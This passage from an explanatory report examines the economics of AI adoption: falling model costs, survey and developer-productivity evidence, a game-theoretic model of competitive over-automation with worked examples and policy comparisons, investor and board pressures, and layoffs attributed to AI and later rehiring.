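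The decline that Gundlach and colleagues found is still much faster than Zhu's 40% a year. This is probably partly because the studies cover different periods and because Gundlach and colleagues concentrated on the models with the best score for their price, using the cheapest provider they could find. On a set of science questions, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year among those models, but only 3.8 among all models. The factor varied even more with the level of performance, from 1.7 for the lowest scores to about 31 for the highest, so an organisation with an easy task should expect smaller savings from now on. For software engineering, the researchers had only 13 data points, and their estimate is compatible with rising costs.

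The same study found that the best models were becoming more expensive to run because they are larger and reason for longer before answering. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the bill still rises tenfold. An organisation that always buys the strongest model could therefore pay more each year, even though work of the previous year's quality costs less.

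Customers most need to know the price of a completed task, but the evidence on that is weakest. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The results were too uncertain to show whether the price had risen or fallen, and Zhu withdrew a result on this that had appeared in an earlier version of the paper. Zhu also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. That estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach each level, and most of the models involved are missing from Zhu's task data. All of these figures come from test questions, which are quite different from insurance claims.

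For many simple tasks, further cuts in the price of the model would hardly change the decision whether to automate. Suppose 10p of the 80p in the first example pays for the model and 70p pays for review. Making the model 90% cheaper would save the organisation 9p a case, while reducing the error rate from 6% to 5% would save 50p.

Price matters more for agents, which may use large numbers of tokens as they work through many steps. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which one in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Michael Chui, a co-author, explains that companies' token use has grown faster than the price per token has fallen.

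### Expected savings and measured returns

McKinsey's survey, which 1,719 people answered in May and June 2026, suggests that companies' use of AI has been growing faster than their profits from it. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of all respondents attributed any improvement in their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same as the year before.

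The share of respondents who reported gains stayed at 37%, and the share who reported gains of at least 5% of earnings stayed at about 6%. This suggests that gains were not growing much at the companies that already benefited. Savings were easier to find within departments. Of the respondents whose organisations used AI in service operations, 38% said it had lowered costs there, although most of them put the reduction at 10% or less.

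Most of the staff cuts expected from AI did not happen. In 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI thought it would shrink their workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14% said it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who responded probably doesn't explain it. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has since risen to 39%.

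These are respondents' own estimates, and few companies can separate the effect of AI on profit from everything else that happened that year. The survey also found that nearly three quarters of the most successful users had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. The redesigns might explain their success, but that group has only 92 respondents, profitable companies may find it easier to pay for a redesign, and McKinsey sells advice on such projects.

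Software development offers better evidence on why returns are slow to appear. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who started using AI tools with similar developers who didn't. With the full range of tools, up to agents that work on their own, the number of code changes rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and the number of software releases by only 30%.

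Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still have to do before software reaches its users. Suppose a release takes four days of writing code and six days of testing, review and approval. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, the release still takes about seven and a half days, and the team can produce roughly 35% more releases. (These figures are invented, and the study used a different method.) The researchers estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes for each other in this work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If AI became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers would use only about 2.5% more of it for each hour they work themselves.

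The researchers also found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. A manager who judged AI by the amount of code written would therefore greatly overestimate what customers got from it. An insurer that counts closed claims could make the same mistake if many of them come back as complaints.

Some gains are well established, though. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company gave randomly selected developers an AI assistant that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more tasks, but the size of the gain is uncertain (the 95% interval is roughly 6% to 46%). The random selection makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey, and the companies ran the experiments as part of their normal business.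 The experiments tested an assistant, so they are weak evidence of what a company would gain by replacing a developer with an agent.

It is also unclear which workers benefit most. In the experiments, less experienced developers gained more. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that a study in *Science* of about 160,000 developers found that less experienced developers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. The developers in that study chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the experiments are better evidence about the particular assistant they tested. Still, a company planning to replace experienced staff with juniors and AI has reason to be cautious.

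Even if AI does make staff more productive, the organisation saves the £6 in the first example only if it spends less on wages or gives staff other useful work. Otherwise, it pays for both the employee and the AI. Managers are likely to notice this mistake because the missing saving affects their own budget. They are less likely to notice the harm that errors do to customers, because most of that cost never appears in the organisation's accounts.

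## How competition pushes firms to automate more than suits them

Automation can also harm other businesses, including the automating firm's competitors. People who lose their jobs spend less, and the firm that dismissed them loses only part of that spending, while its rivals lose the rest. If every firm in an industry responds to the same incentive, they may all automate so much that their own profits fall.

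*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this problem mathematically. The model leaves out the mistakes that made automation costly to customers in the per-case calculation, and assumes that AI does each task exactly as well as a person for less money. Firms in the model still automate too much.

### Seven shops on an island

The model describes a single industry of identical firms. An invented example is an island with seven equally large shops. Each employs 1,000 people at £30,000 a year, and the staff spend half their income in the seven shops. AI can do any of their jobs for £9,000 a year. People who lose their jobs replace 30% of their lost income through new work or benefits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the same proportions to illustrate their results.

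| Symbol | Meaning | With the wage set to 1 | On the island |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | Cost of AI per task | 0.30 | £9,000 |
| *s* | Saving per automated task (wage minus *c*) | 0.70 | £21,000 |
| *ℓ* | Spending the industry loses per automated task | 0.35 | £10,500 |
| *N* | Number of firms | 7 | 7 |
| *k* | How steeply integration costs rise | 1 | £30,000 |

Each person does one task, so the share of tasks a shop automates, *α*, is also the share of its staff it dismisses. A dismissed employee loses 70% of £30,000, or £21,000, and would have spent half of that in the shops, so *ℓ* is £10,500.

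Shops automate the easiest jobs first. The cost of fitting AI into the next job, *kα*, rises from almost nothing for the first job to £30,000 for the last.

### How much each shop automates

A shop that automates one more job saves *s* and pays *kα* to integrate the AI. The industry loses *ℓ* in sales, but the shops share sales equally, so this shop loses only *ℓ/N*, or £1,500. Its extra profit from the job is:

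*s − ℓ/N − kα*

The shop keeps automating until the extra profit falls to zero, which happens at:

*α = (s − ℓ/N) / k = 0.70 − 0.05 = 65%*

If the seven shops wanted the highest joint profit, they would count the whole loss of sales:

*α = (s − ℓ) / k = 0.70 − 0.35 = 35%*

The gap between the two rates is *ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k*, or 30 percentage points. (These formulas apply as long as both rates are between 0% and 100%.)

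Once the seven shops have automated 35% of their jobs, automating the next one would save £21,000, cost £10,500 to integrate and reduce the industry's sales by £10,500, so the shops together would gain nothing. But the shop that automates it would still gain £9,000, because the other six would bear £9,000 of the lost sales.

Each shop's yearly profit is £1.84 million higher than with no automation if all seven stop at 35%, but only £0.49 million higher at 65%. Competition therefore costs the shops almost three quarters of the possible gain. The total income of each shop's current and former staff falls from £30 million with no automation to £22.7 million at 35% and £16.4 million at 65%.

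The 35% rate is best for the shops' owners but not for the island as a whole, because the staff would be best off with no automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also calculate what a planner would choose if they gave some weight to workers' income. With these numbers, a planner who gave workers' income one third of the weight and profits two thirds would allow no automation.

### More competitors and better AI

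A single shop with no rivals would bear the whole £10,500, so it would stop at automating 35% of jobs. Two shops would automate 52.5%, seven would automate 65%, and a very large number would approach 70%. Most of the increase therefore comes from the first few competitors. This is a narrow argument for monopoly, because the model fixes how much each firm produces and so leaves out the usual objection that a monopolist sells less and charges more.

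Tsoukalas says in HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?* that the pull towards automation grows as AI gets cheaper and more capable. Cheaper AI makes the shops automate more, but it raises the rate that would be best for all of them together by the same amount, so the gap stays at 30 points. More productive AI widens the gap, because if AI lets a shop sell more than its staff could, each shop automates further in the hope of taking customers from the others. All seven do the same, so none gains customers.

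### Why foresight and agreements fail

Each shop in the model knows how many jobs the others will automate and how this will affect sales. But rivals' decisions don't change what a shop gains from automating one more job. It saves £21,000 and bears £1,500 of the lost sales. Automating 65% of jobs is therefore the most profitable choice whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy.

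The incentive is easiest to see in a simpler version with no integration costs. Suppose AI costs £21,000 per job. Automating a job then saves £9,000, which is less than the £10,500 of spending the industry loses. The table shows how one shop's yearly profit changes.

| | Six rivals keep their staff | Six rivals automate every job |
|---|---|---|
| **This shop keeps its staff** | No change | −£9.0 million |
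| **This shop automates every job** | +£7.5 million | −£1.5 million |

The shop is £7.5 million better off if it automates, whatever its rivals do. But when all seven automate, each is £1.5 million worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises only when the saving is smaller than the lost spending. If AI cost £9,000 and took no effort to integrate, all seven shops would gain from automating everything.

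In the main example, suppose the seven shops agreed to stop at 35%. A shop that broke the agreement and automated 65% would gain £1.35 million a year, while the other six would lose £2.7 million between them. If only four shops agreed to hold back, they would choose 50% and the other three would stay at 65%.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the full agreement would be hard to enforce, partly because a shop can't easily see how many tasks a rival has automated. If it found out, it could retaliate by automating more itself, but that wouldn't reverse the rival's automation. A competition authority would probably also object to rivals agreeing to keep their costs up.

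### Which policies would close the gap

The paper compares six policies. The table applies them to the island, with invented sizes for those that need one.

| Policy | Rate the shops choose | Jointly best rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Retraining that raises replaced income from 30% to 60% | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
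| Giving staff all the profits | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Agreement among four of the seven shops | 50% (members only) | 35% | 15 |
| Tax of £9,000 per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A universal basic income supports people who lose their jobs, but it doesn't change a shop's incentive to automate, because it adds the same amount to the shop's sales however many jobs the shop automates. Over time, it could slightly widen the gap between how much shops automate and how much would suit them, because higher profits would attract new shops and each would then bear a smaller share of the spending lost to automation. A tax on profits takes the same percentage at every rate of automation, so the most profitable rate doesn't change.

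Sharing profits with staff brings some money back to the shops, but staff spend only half of it there, and most of that goes to rival shops. Severance pay would also narrow the gap between how much the shops automate and how much would suit them. Neither closes the gap, because a shop's staff have no reason to bargain over the sales that its rivals lose.

The tax on automation works because it raises the cost of automating each additional job. A shop already bears £1,500 of the lost sales, and the tax adds the other £9,000. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm a decision does to others.

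The shops benefit from the tax only if they get the revenue back. The tax would raise £3.15 million a year from each shop. If the government returned this as a fixed payment, every shop would keep the full gain from stopping at 35%. If the government kept it, each shop would be about £1.8 million worse off than with no tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that over-automation harms owners as well as workers, but they also favour spending the revenue on displaced workers. Successful retraining would restore some of the shops' sales, but owners would still have good reason to oppose the tax.

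According to the abstract of the March 2026 version, "only" such a tax can correct the problem. Unpopular Front, a political newsletter, quotes a reworded abstract that leaves out "only". The weaker claim is more accurate, because the paper compares six policies rather than all possible ones. For example, a subsidy of £9,000 for every job still done by a person would reduce the saving from automation by the same amount, and the shops would again choose 35%. The government would then have to pay £5.85 million a year per shop instead of collecting revenue.

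Either policy would require the government to know which tasks a firm had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and procurement records, which might work for a shop that replaced its cashiers with machines. Automation is harder to identify with general-purpose AI, because an insurer could keep one claims handler to approve the AI system's decisions without reading them, and describe the system as assistance. A tax on automation would give the insurer a reason to do so. A tax in one country could also push the automated work abroad.

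### Whether workers replace their lost income

The island example assumes that people replace only 30% of the income they lose. If they replaced all of it, the industry would lose no spending and the gap would disappear. If automation led to better-paid work, the shops would automate too little. For example, if new jobs paid 20% more than the old ones, the shops would automate 71% of jobs when 80% would be best for them jointly, because each would receive only a seventh of the extra spending. The right policy would then be to subsidize automation.

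Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, partly because earlier research found that displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses of earnings. That evidence is less decisive than it looks, because spending depends on workers' total earnings, whoever earns them. If a dismissed cashier never recovers her income but a school-leaver gets a new job at her old pay, shops' sales may still recover fully.

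The new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe are therefore the main force against the trap, provided they appear quickly enough. In their theory, falling wages also slow automation by making workers cheaper. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that this reduces the excess automation but doesn't eliminate it. Each lost job removes less spending when wages are lower, but a shop still bears only a seventh of that loss.

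*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a different reason why firms might automate too much. Displaced workers move to new jobs slowly and can't borrow enough to support themselves in the meantime. Firms ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate.

In their account, the harm falls on workers rather than on rival firms, so a monopolist would over-automate too. The argument also holds even if the workers aren't the industry's customers, which makes it more convincing for most industries, since few sell much to their own staff.

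### Whether the spending disappears

People on the island spend half their income in the seven shops, but claims handlers spend far less of theirs on home insurance. If a claims handler spends 2%, each automated job would cost the insurance industry £420 a year in sales. Seven insurers would then automate 69.8% of jobs, only slightly more than the 68.6% that would be best for them jointly, so the trap hardly exists within an industry like this.

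Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. That is a fair point, but it weakens some of their other conclusions. If most of the lost spending would have gone to other industries, a monopolist insurer would over-automate too, and an agreement among all seven insurers would achieve little. The argument then has to cover the whole economy, where it matters what owners do with the money they save.

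In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry, but the paper also considers owners who spend some there. If they spent half their profits in the island's shops, the gap would fall from 30 points to 26. If they spent 90%, it would fall to 13 points, and it would approach zero as the share approached 100%.

In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Albrecht (2026) argues that income doesn't vanish when it moves from workers to owners. Albrecht was responding to an essay by Citrini Research, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later cited. The essay imagines a near future of "Ghost GDP", in which profits soar while white-collar workers lose their jobs and real wage growth collapses (Brady, 2026, in Fortune). Albrecht replies that all output is income to someone, and that owners spend part of it while their savings pay for investments such as data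 centres. If this is right, the relevant share for the whole economy is close to 100%, and the gap is small.

Albrecht also argues that falling prices would stop a downward spiral, because people buy more when things get cheaper. Prices do fall in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, but the shops sell as much as before and take in less money, so lower prices don't protect their profits. Lower prices do help anyone who still has an income. The paper's estimates of the loss leave out this benefit because they count only money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this when they discuss more productive AI.

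His argument about investment depends on owners' savings being put to use, but a company that expects weak sales may not build anything. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model this possibility for the whole economy. In their model, firms again ignore how their automation affects other firms' sales. If the government and central bank do nothing, the fall in workers' income reduces spending, firms invest less, and the economy enters a slump with high unemployment.

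The result is very different if the central bank keeps the economy at full employment. Investment then rises, output grows, and workers eventually consume more, because their smaller share of a much larger output is still worth more than before. But the central bank may struggle to do this. In the short run, automation makes it harder to support jobs without raising inflation. Later, interest rates may need to fall below zero.

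Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest adding employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, and they say they are not predicting a slump. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, says a slump would be more likely if owners already had most of what they wanted and spent little of their extra income, however cheap products became.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model covers a single period and includes no central bank or investment. It explains well why a firm wouldn't limit its automation to protect its industry's sales, but it is much weaker evidence that the economy as a whole would run short of spending.

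They suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in fragmented industries that use very capable AI, but they accept that there have been too few layoffs so far to detect the effect. The flat gains in McKinsey's survey are not a sign of the trap, because few respondents said AI had led to staff cuts.

### Racing to launch first

Competition can also lead firms to cut testing and review so they can launch before their rivals. This problem is separate from lost spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model can't represent it, because the model assumes that all firms act at once and that AI makes no mistakes.

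Suppose two home insurers are each preparing a claims agent, and that proper testing would delay the launch by three months. An insurer that launches without testing loses £1 million to complaints and corrections. If only one of them skips the tests, it also takes £3 million of business from the other. (These figures are invented.)

| First insurer's gain or loss | Second insurer tests | Second insurer skips tests |
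|---|---|---|
| **First insurer tests** | No change | −£3 million |
| **First insurer skips tests** | +£2 million | −£1 million |

Each insurer does better by skipping the tests, but when both skip them, each loses £1 million and neither gains any business. The table leaves out the losses to claimants whom the untested agents wrongly refuse.

A tax on automation wouldn't help here, because it would charge the same for a tested agent as for an untested one. A rule requiring both insurers to test their agents would make each insurer £1 million better off and protect claimants. The insurers might support it if each trusted the regulator to enforce it on the other. The rule would also be easier to enforce than a limit on automation, since an inspector can ask for test records.

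How hard firms race depends on how much they gain by being first. If the early insurer won less than £1 million of business, skipping the tests wouldn't be profitable. Few people choose home insurance based on which software handles the claims, so insurers may not gain much. The software firm that sells the agent could gain more, because an insurer that has connected one product to its records is unlikely to switch soon.

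### Whether firms follow their rivals

A firm might also adopt AI simply because its rivals have. The economist James Crotty called a similar pattern "competitively coerced investment", as Unpopular Front explains. A company may doubt that a new technology will pay off but buy it anyway because it fears what will happen if its competitors adopt it first.

Unpopular Front sees Crotty's idea in *The AI Layoff Trap*, but the two explanations differ on what a firm would do if its rivals held back. A firm driven by fear, as in Crotty's explanation, would automate less, whereas a firm in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model would automate just as much. Evidence that firms copy one another would therefore support Crotty's explanation without confirming the model.

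Firms in the same industry often adopt a technology at the same time without reacting to each other, so it is hard to tell whether competition pushed them to adopt it. American finance and insurance businesses, for example, use AI more than businesses in general. They may be reacting to each other, or they may all have a lot of paperwork that language models handle well. A researcher could separate these explanations by finding firms that adopted AI for a reason their rivals didn't share, such as a grant open to only some of them, and checking whether the rivals followed.

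Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 study by Li, Huang and Shi as evidence that competitive pressure speeds up adoption. But as they describe it, the study found that firms under scrutiny over labour issues invested specifically in AI automation, which is evidence of pressure from publicity rather than from competitors.

Adoption figures suggest that most firms are not yet under strong pressure to automate. Most American businesses report no recent use of AI, and most that use it do so only to help people with their tasks. If competition were forcing firms across the economy to automate, far more of them should be doing so. But these figures are averages, and the pressure to match rivals could still be strong in customer support or software, where AI can already do much of the work and customers can switch suppliers quickly.

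## Pressure from investors, managers and suppliers

People who will never use an AI system can push an organisation to adopt it. For example, a home insurer's chief executive might announce an AI claims agent in March and face shareholders' questions about savings in May. The insurer may need a year of complaints and appeals to learn how often the agent wrongly refuses claims, and until then investors and directors have little information beyond the announcement.

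### What investors reward

Many executives believe that investors like job cuts better when the company says AI made them possible. In CBS News' *AI job cuts are rising* (2026), Greg Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that layoffs usually look bad to investors but that citing AI is "positive from a communications standpoint". Peter Cappelli, a management professor, described AI layoffs to CFO Brew as "the kind of thing investors want to hear".

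Investors don't seem to have rewarded companies for recent layoffs attributed to reasons such as automation. Goldman Sachs analysts matched layoff announcements with companies' earnings reports and share prices. Clifford (2025), in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*, reports that the recent increase in announcements came mainly from companies that gave such reasons, and that their shares fell by an average of 2%. HR Grapevine's *Companies who cut jobs for 'efficiency' underperforming market rivals, Goldman finds* (2025) describes the 2% as a shortfall against the broader market, and as a reversal of the earlier pattern. The companies' debt and interest costs had also grown faster than their industry peers', and their profits had grown more slowly. The analysts think investors didn't believe the companies' explanation for the layoffs.

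The broadcaster CNBC followed 23 S&P 500 companies that had linked layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them traded below their share price on the day of the announcement, with an average fall of about 25%, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). This is weak evidence that investors punish such cuts, because 13 or more of the 23 would fall about a third of the time if each share were equally likely to rise or fall.

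Talking about AI seems to raise share prices for a while. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied non-financial companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. They scored each company's AI talk by counting AI terms in its financial reports and having an AI model rate how exaggerated its investor slides were. They also looked for signs of real investment, such as patents on core algorithms and the share of pay that went to key technical staff. Talk did not predict later investment. Shares in the companies that exaggerated most earned unusually high returns in the three to six months after disclosure, and unusually low ones between six and twelve months.

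Wen and Guo also summarise a study of American companies by Li (2025), in which talk about AI raised returns around earnings announcements, but only real AI investment went with higher returns over the next 180 trading days. Neither result is about automation in particular, and the Chinese scores depend partly on a model's judgement of what counts as exaggeration. Still, a chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's share price can gain from an announcement before anyone knows whether the system works. Executives who expect investors to reward them can feel the same pressure even if investors don't.

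### Boards and usage targets

*AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that company boards are pressing chief executives to get some value from the money already spent on AI. One human resources executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the money had bought. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive recruitment firm, says some companies are replacing 20% to 30% of their leadership teams because those people "can't make the jump into AI". Christian earns his living from replacing executives, so his claim is poor evidence of how common such replacements are. But executives who hear such stories have good reason to launch a visible AI project.

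Chief executives also announce savings from AI before they have made them. In 2025, Amazon's Andy Jassy told staff in a memo that he expected the company to need fewer white-collar employees over the next few years as it invested in AI agents, according to CBS News' *More companies are pointing to AI as they lay off employees*. A manager who reads this will probably plan for a smaller team, whether or not an agent can yet do the team's work.

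Managers often track how much staff use AI because usage is easier to measure than better decisions. Amazon had an internal leaderboard for AI use, and employees started gaming it, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). When the internet company Cloudflare cut 1,100 jobs, its internal AI use had risen by 600%, according to ITPro's *Enterprises keep cutting staff for AI*. This rise is evidence that staff are using the tools more, but not that their work is better or that fewer people can do the same work.

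Usage targets can also weaken human oversight. Suppose an insurer scored its claims handlers on the share of claims they settled through an AI agent. A handler who investigated a doubtful refusal herself, outside the system, would lower her score. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, recommends that companies start from a specific problem and test AI against the way they already work. The insurer could compare settlement times and the share of refusals overturned on appeal before and after introducing the agent.

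### AI inside software the organisation already has

Sometimes an organisation gets AI because its existing supplier adds it, without ever really choosing a system. The trade publication Human Resources Director reports that Workday and ADP, whose software many large employers use for staff records and payroll, keep adding AI features. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, says many companies he works with run on Microsoft software and approve Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, for internal use. The Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners found that small firms often get AI this way too.

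Bundling AI with software that a customer already uses has advantages, because the supplier has already passed the customer's security checks and staff know the program. But the customer may not ask what the new feature is for and whether it works, as it usually would when buying a new product. An insurer could go from using AI to summarise claims to using it to recommend refusals through two routine updates, without testing either feature.

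Suppliers also have reason to accept losses to win customers early. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, forecasts that spending on AI agent software will rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026 and $376.3 billion in 2027. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a product sells below cost, because price lists don't show what it costs to run.

A customer risks dismissing staff because of an AI price that won't last. In the earlier invented example, AI saved the insurer £3.20 a case, so the supplier could raise its price by up to that much before people became cheaper again. Suppose the insurer has since dismissed the eight handlers who dealt with its 40,000 claims a year, and replacing them would cost £10,000 each. That adds £2 a claim to the first-year cost of going back to people, so the supplier could raise its price by up to £5.20 a claim before the insurer would save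 money that year by switching back. An insurer that kept a few handlers, or negotiated a price for several years, would be in a much stronger position.

### Staff who don't wait for approval

Employees can also bring AI into an organisation before its managers have decided whether to adopt it. Challenger says many companies forbid staff to put company data into outside models and limit them to approved tools, but he also finds that IT staff and people using AI privately rely on Claude and ChatGPT. In some American firms, workers use AI although the firm hasn't formally adopted it. This use isn't necessarily forbidden, since many small firms have no rule against it.

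A claims handler with a backlog might paste a plumber's report into her personal chatbot account to get a summary. The insurer then has no record of the summary, and the claimant's details have gone to a company the insurer may have no contract with. If the summary leaves out a sentence about a sudden leak and the insurer refuses the claim, nobody reviewing the refusal later will know that AI was involved.

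Managers who discover this can ban it, but a ban is hard to enforce and may slow the work. Buying an approved tool quickly is therefore often safer, even if nobody has tested it on claims. The insurer then at least gets a contract and a log. However, it would be adopting AI because its staff already had, and a tool's popularity with handlers is weak evidence that it treats claimants correctly.

### Layoffs as a test case

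Dismissing people because of AI commits an organisation to the technology more than running a pilot does. Layoffs are therefore a good way to check whether companies wait for proof before committing to AI. Challenger's firm tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give.

| Period | Announced cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | Under 5% |
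| 2026, as reported in May | Nearly 50,000 | About 17% |
| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | About 24% |
| November 2026 alone | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | About 21% |

The November figures come from *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German market report, and the earlier ones from CBS News and Human Resources Director. Job cuts attributed to AI have more than doubled, even though employers announced 41% fewer job cuts overall from January to November than in the same months of 2025, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026).

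A few large announcements can sharply change the count of job cuts attributed to AI. Employers attributed a total of only about 8,700 cuts to AI from August to October, then nearly 21,000 in November. Technology companies accounted for 51,000 of the cuts in 2025, but consumer goods makers and insurers have started to cite AI too. Procter & Gamble plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record, though not all were related to AI. According to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026), Challenger says Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" their cuts to AI.

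These numbers are small relative to the American labour market. In the last week of November, 181,000 people made a first claim for unemployment benefit, the fewest since 1969 in a week shortened by a holiday. That is more than all the job cuts employers attributed to AI in eleven months, and some of those cuts are planned for future years.

The count relies on employers' own explanations, which may not be true. Ben May of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspects that some hired too many people and are "trying to dress up layoffs as a good news story". Lisa Simon, chief economist at the labour data company Revelio Labs, calls AI "a little bit of a front and an excuse" for closing departments that companies no longer want. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accused companies of "AI washing" their layoffs, although OpenAI benefits if people don't blame AI for job losses. Goldman Sachs'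 finding about debt and profits is better evidence than these opinions because it comes from the companies' accounts.

AI can also lead to layoffs even when it does none of the dismissed workers' tasks, because companies can cut staff to help pay for data centres and software. Computer Weekly's *Tech sector job losses show AI replacement in action* reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors a leaner workforce would help "offset the substantial investments we're making".

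Block, the financial technology company run by Jack Dorsey, made one of the clearest claims that AI could replace workers. In February 2026, it announced that it would cut its staff from around 10,000 to 6,000. Dorsey told shareholders that a much smaller team, "using the tools we're building", could do more and do it better. The wording suggests that Block was relying partly on tools it hadn't finished. Outsiders could test his claim by checking whether Block kept up its output and service with 6,000 people, and whether it later hired for the roles it had cut.

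Gartner's survey is the most direct evidence on whether companies wait for results from AI before cutting staff. In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner questioned 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion that were piloting or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% of these companies had reduced their workforce, most of them by 1% to 15%. Companies with good returns and companies with poor returns had cut staff at nearly the same rate, which suggests that they did not wait for proof. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst, says many chief executives use layoffs to demonstrate quick returns on AI.

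The survey fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. It left out companies with no such tools, so there is no way to tell how many of the 80% would have cut staff anyway. It also covered older kinds of automation, such as software that follows fixed rules. And a company may cut staff long before the returns arrive. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), by Mark Ma, includes one finding that points the other way. Ma found no measurable link between productivity and managers' optimism about AI, but did find one between productivity and layoffs tied to AI. That might mean the companies that dismiss people have put AI to serious use. But sales per employee, a common measure of productivity, rise as soon as a company dismisses people, whatever the AI does.

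Job cuts attributed to AI can affect safety even when AI was not the real reason for them. Suppose the insurer needs to save money, dismisses four of its eight handlers and tells investors that the claims agent made this possible. If the number of claims stays the same, each remaining handler has half as long for each one, and the easiest way to cope is to approve whatever the agent proposes. The agent, which was bought to assist the handlers, would then be deciding claims, though nobody had tested whether it was good enough to do so.

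Layoff counts also leave out companies that stop hiring. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI reduced American payroll growth by roughly 16,000 jobs a month over the year to May 2026. That is about 190,000 jobs, more than the number of layoffs attributed to AI. A company that leaves vacancies open takes less risk than one that lays people off, because it keeps its experienced staff and can start hiring again if the system works less well than expected.

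### Inertia, liability and cost

Most organisations change slowly, even under pressure. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic listed "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. Executives told Peck they would have to redesign whole workflows to get much out of AI. The weak returns measured so far have made companies outside the technology sector more cautious. According to Cappelli, finance chiefs are starting to limit spending on AI and now ask what it will cost in total, including the cost of mistakes.

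Fear of liability can stop a project. Banks worry about hackers, and about having to pay when an AI agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. Rob Hornby, joint head of the consulting firm AlixPartners, says companies that think they might be liable are halting such work. Fear of liability protects customers when a bank expects to pay for the mistake, but it does much less for a policyholder whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim and expects few people to appeal.

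Inertia is cruder still, because it delays good systems as well as bad ones. But an insurer that waits a year can learn from complaints about its competitors' systems before using AI to handle its own customers' claims.

### Companies that hired people back

Some companies have found that they cut too far. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had stopped hiring and boasted that AI could replace its staff, but in May 2025 it began recruiting customer service workers again. Clifford reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers should know that "there will always be a human if you want". He also admitted that Klarna had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs, according to KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*. The reversal was partial, since Klarna describes the new group as a small number of highly skilled people for difficult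 or sensitive cases, according to ETV Bharat's *AI ਦਾ ਘੱਟ ਹੋ ਰਿਹਾ ਅਸਰ* (2026).

Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations. It kept the tools, and says that AI combined with its engineers' expertise has improved quality.

Surveys suggest that companies that cut jobs because of AI fairly often rehire. The workforce planning company Orgvue found that 32% of them had to, according to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI*. In a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, 32% of American hiring managers whose companies had eliminated roles because of AI said they had later filled the same or similar ones. Some of this rehiring had causes other than failures of the technology. Among the managers who had refilled roles, 38% said the work needed more human oversight than expected, but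 39% cited growing demand. Both firms sell services to companies that are hiring or reorganising.

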